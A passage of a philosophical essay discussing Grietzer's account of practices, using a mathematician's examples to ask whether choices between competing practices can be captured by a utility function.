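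People engaged in a practice also seem to care about results. Grietzer imagines a billionaire who offers $100 billion to mathematical research if a leading mathematician does some long division by hand. The division isn't excellent mathematics, but many mathematicians would surely do it for the sake of the field.

People also have to choose between practices. A mathematician's seminar may clash with her daughter's concert, and the standards of mathematics don't settle which she should attend. Grietzer says people should handle such conflicts carefully, kindly and honestly, but the mathematician could do that whichever event she chose. She still has to decide how much each matters to her. If she trades one off against the other at a consistent rate, a utility function can describe her choices. If she can't rank the two, as the other woman couldn't rank law and music, she may not have a utility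 function even after reflection.
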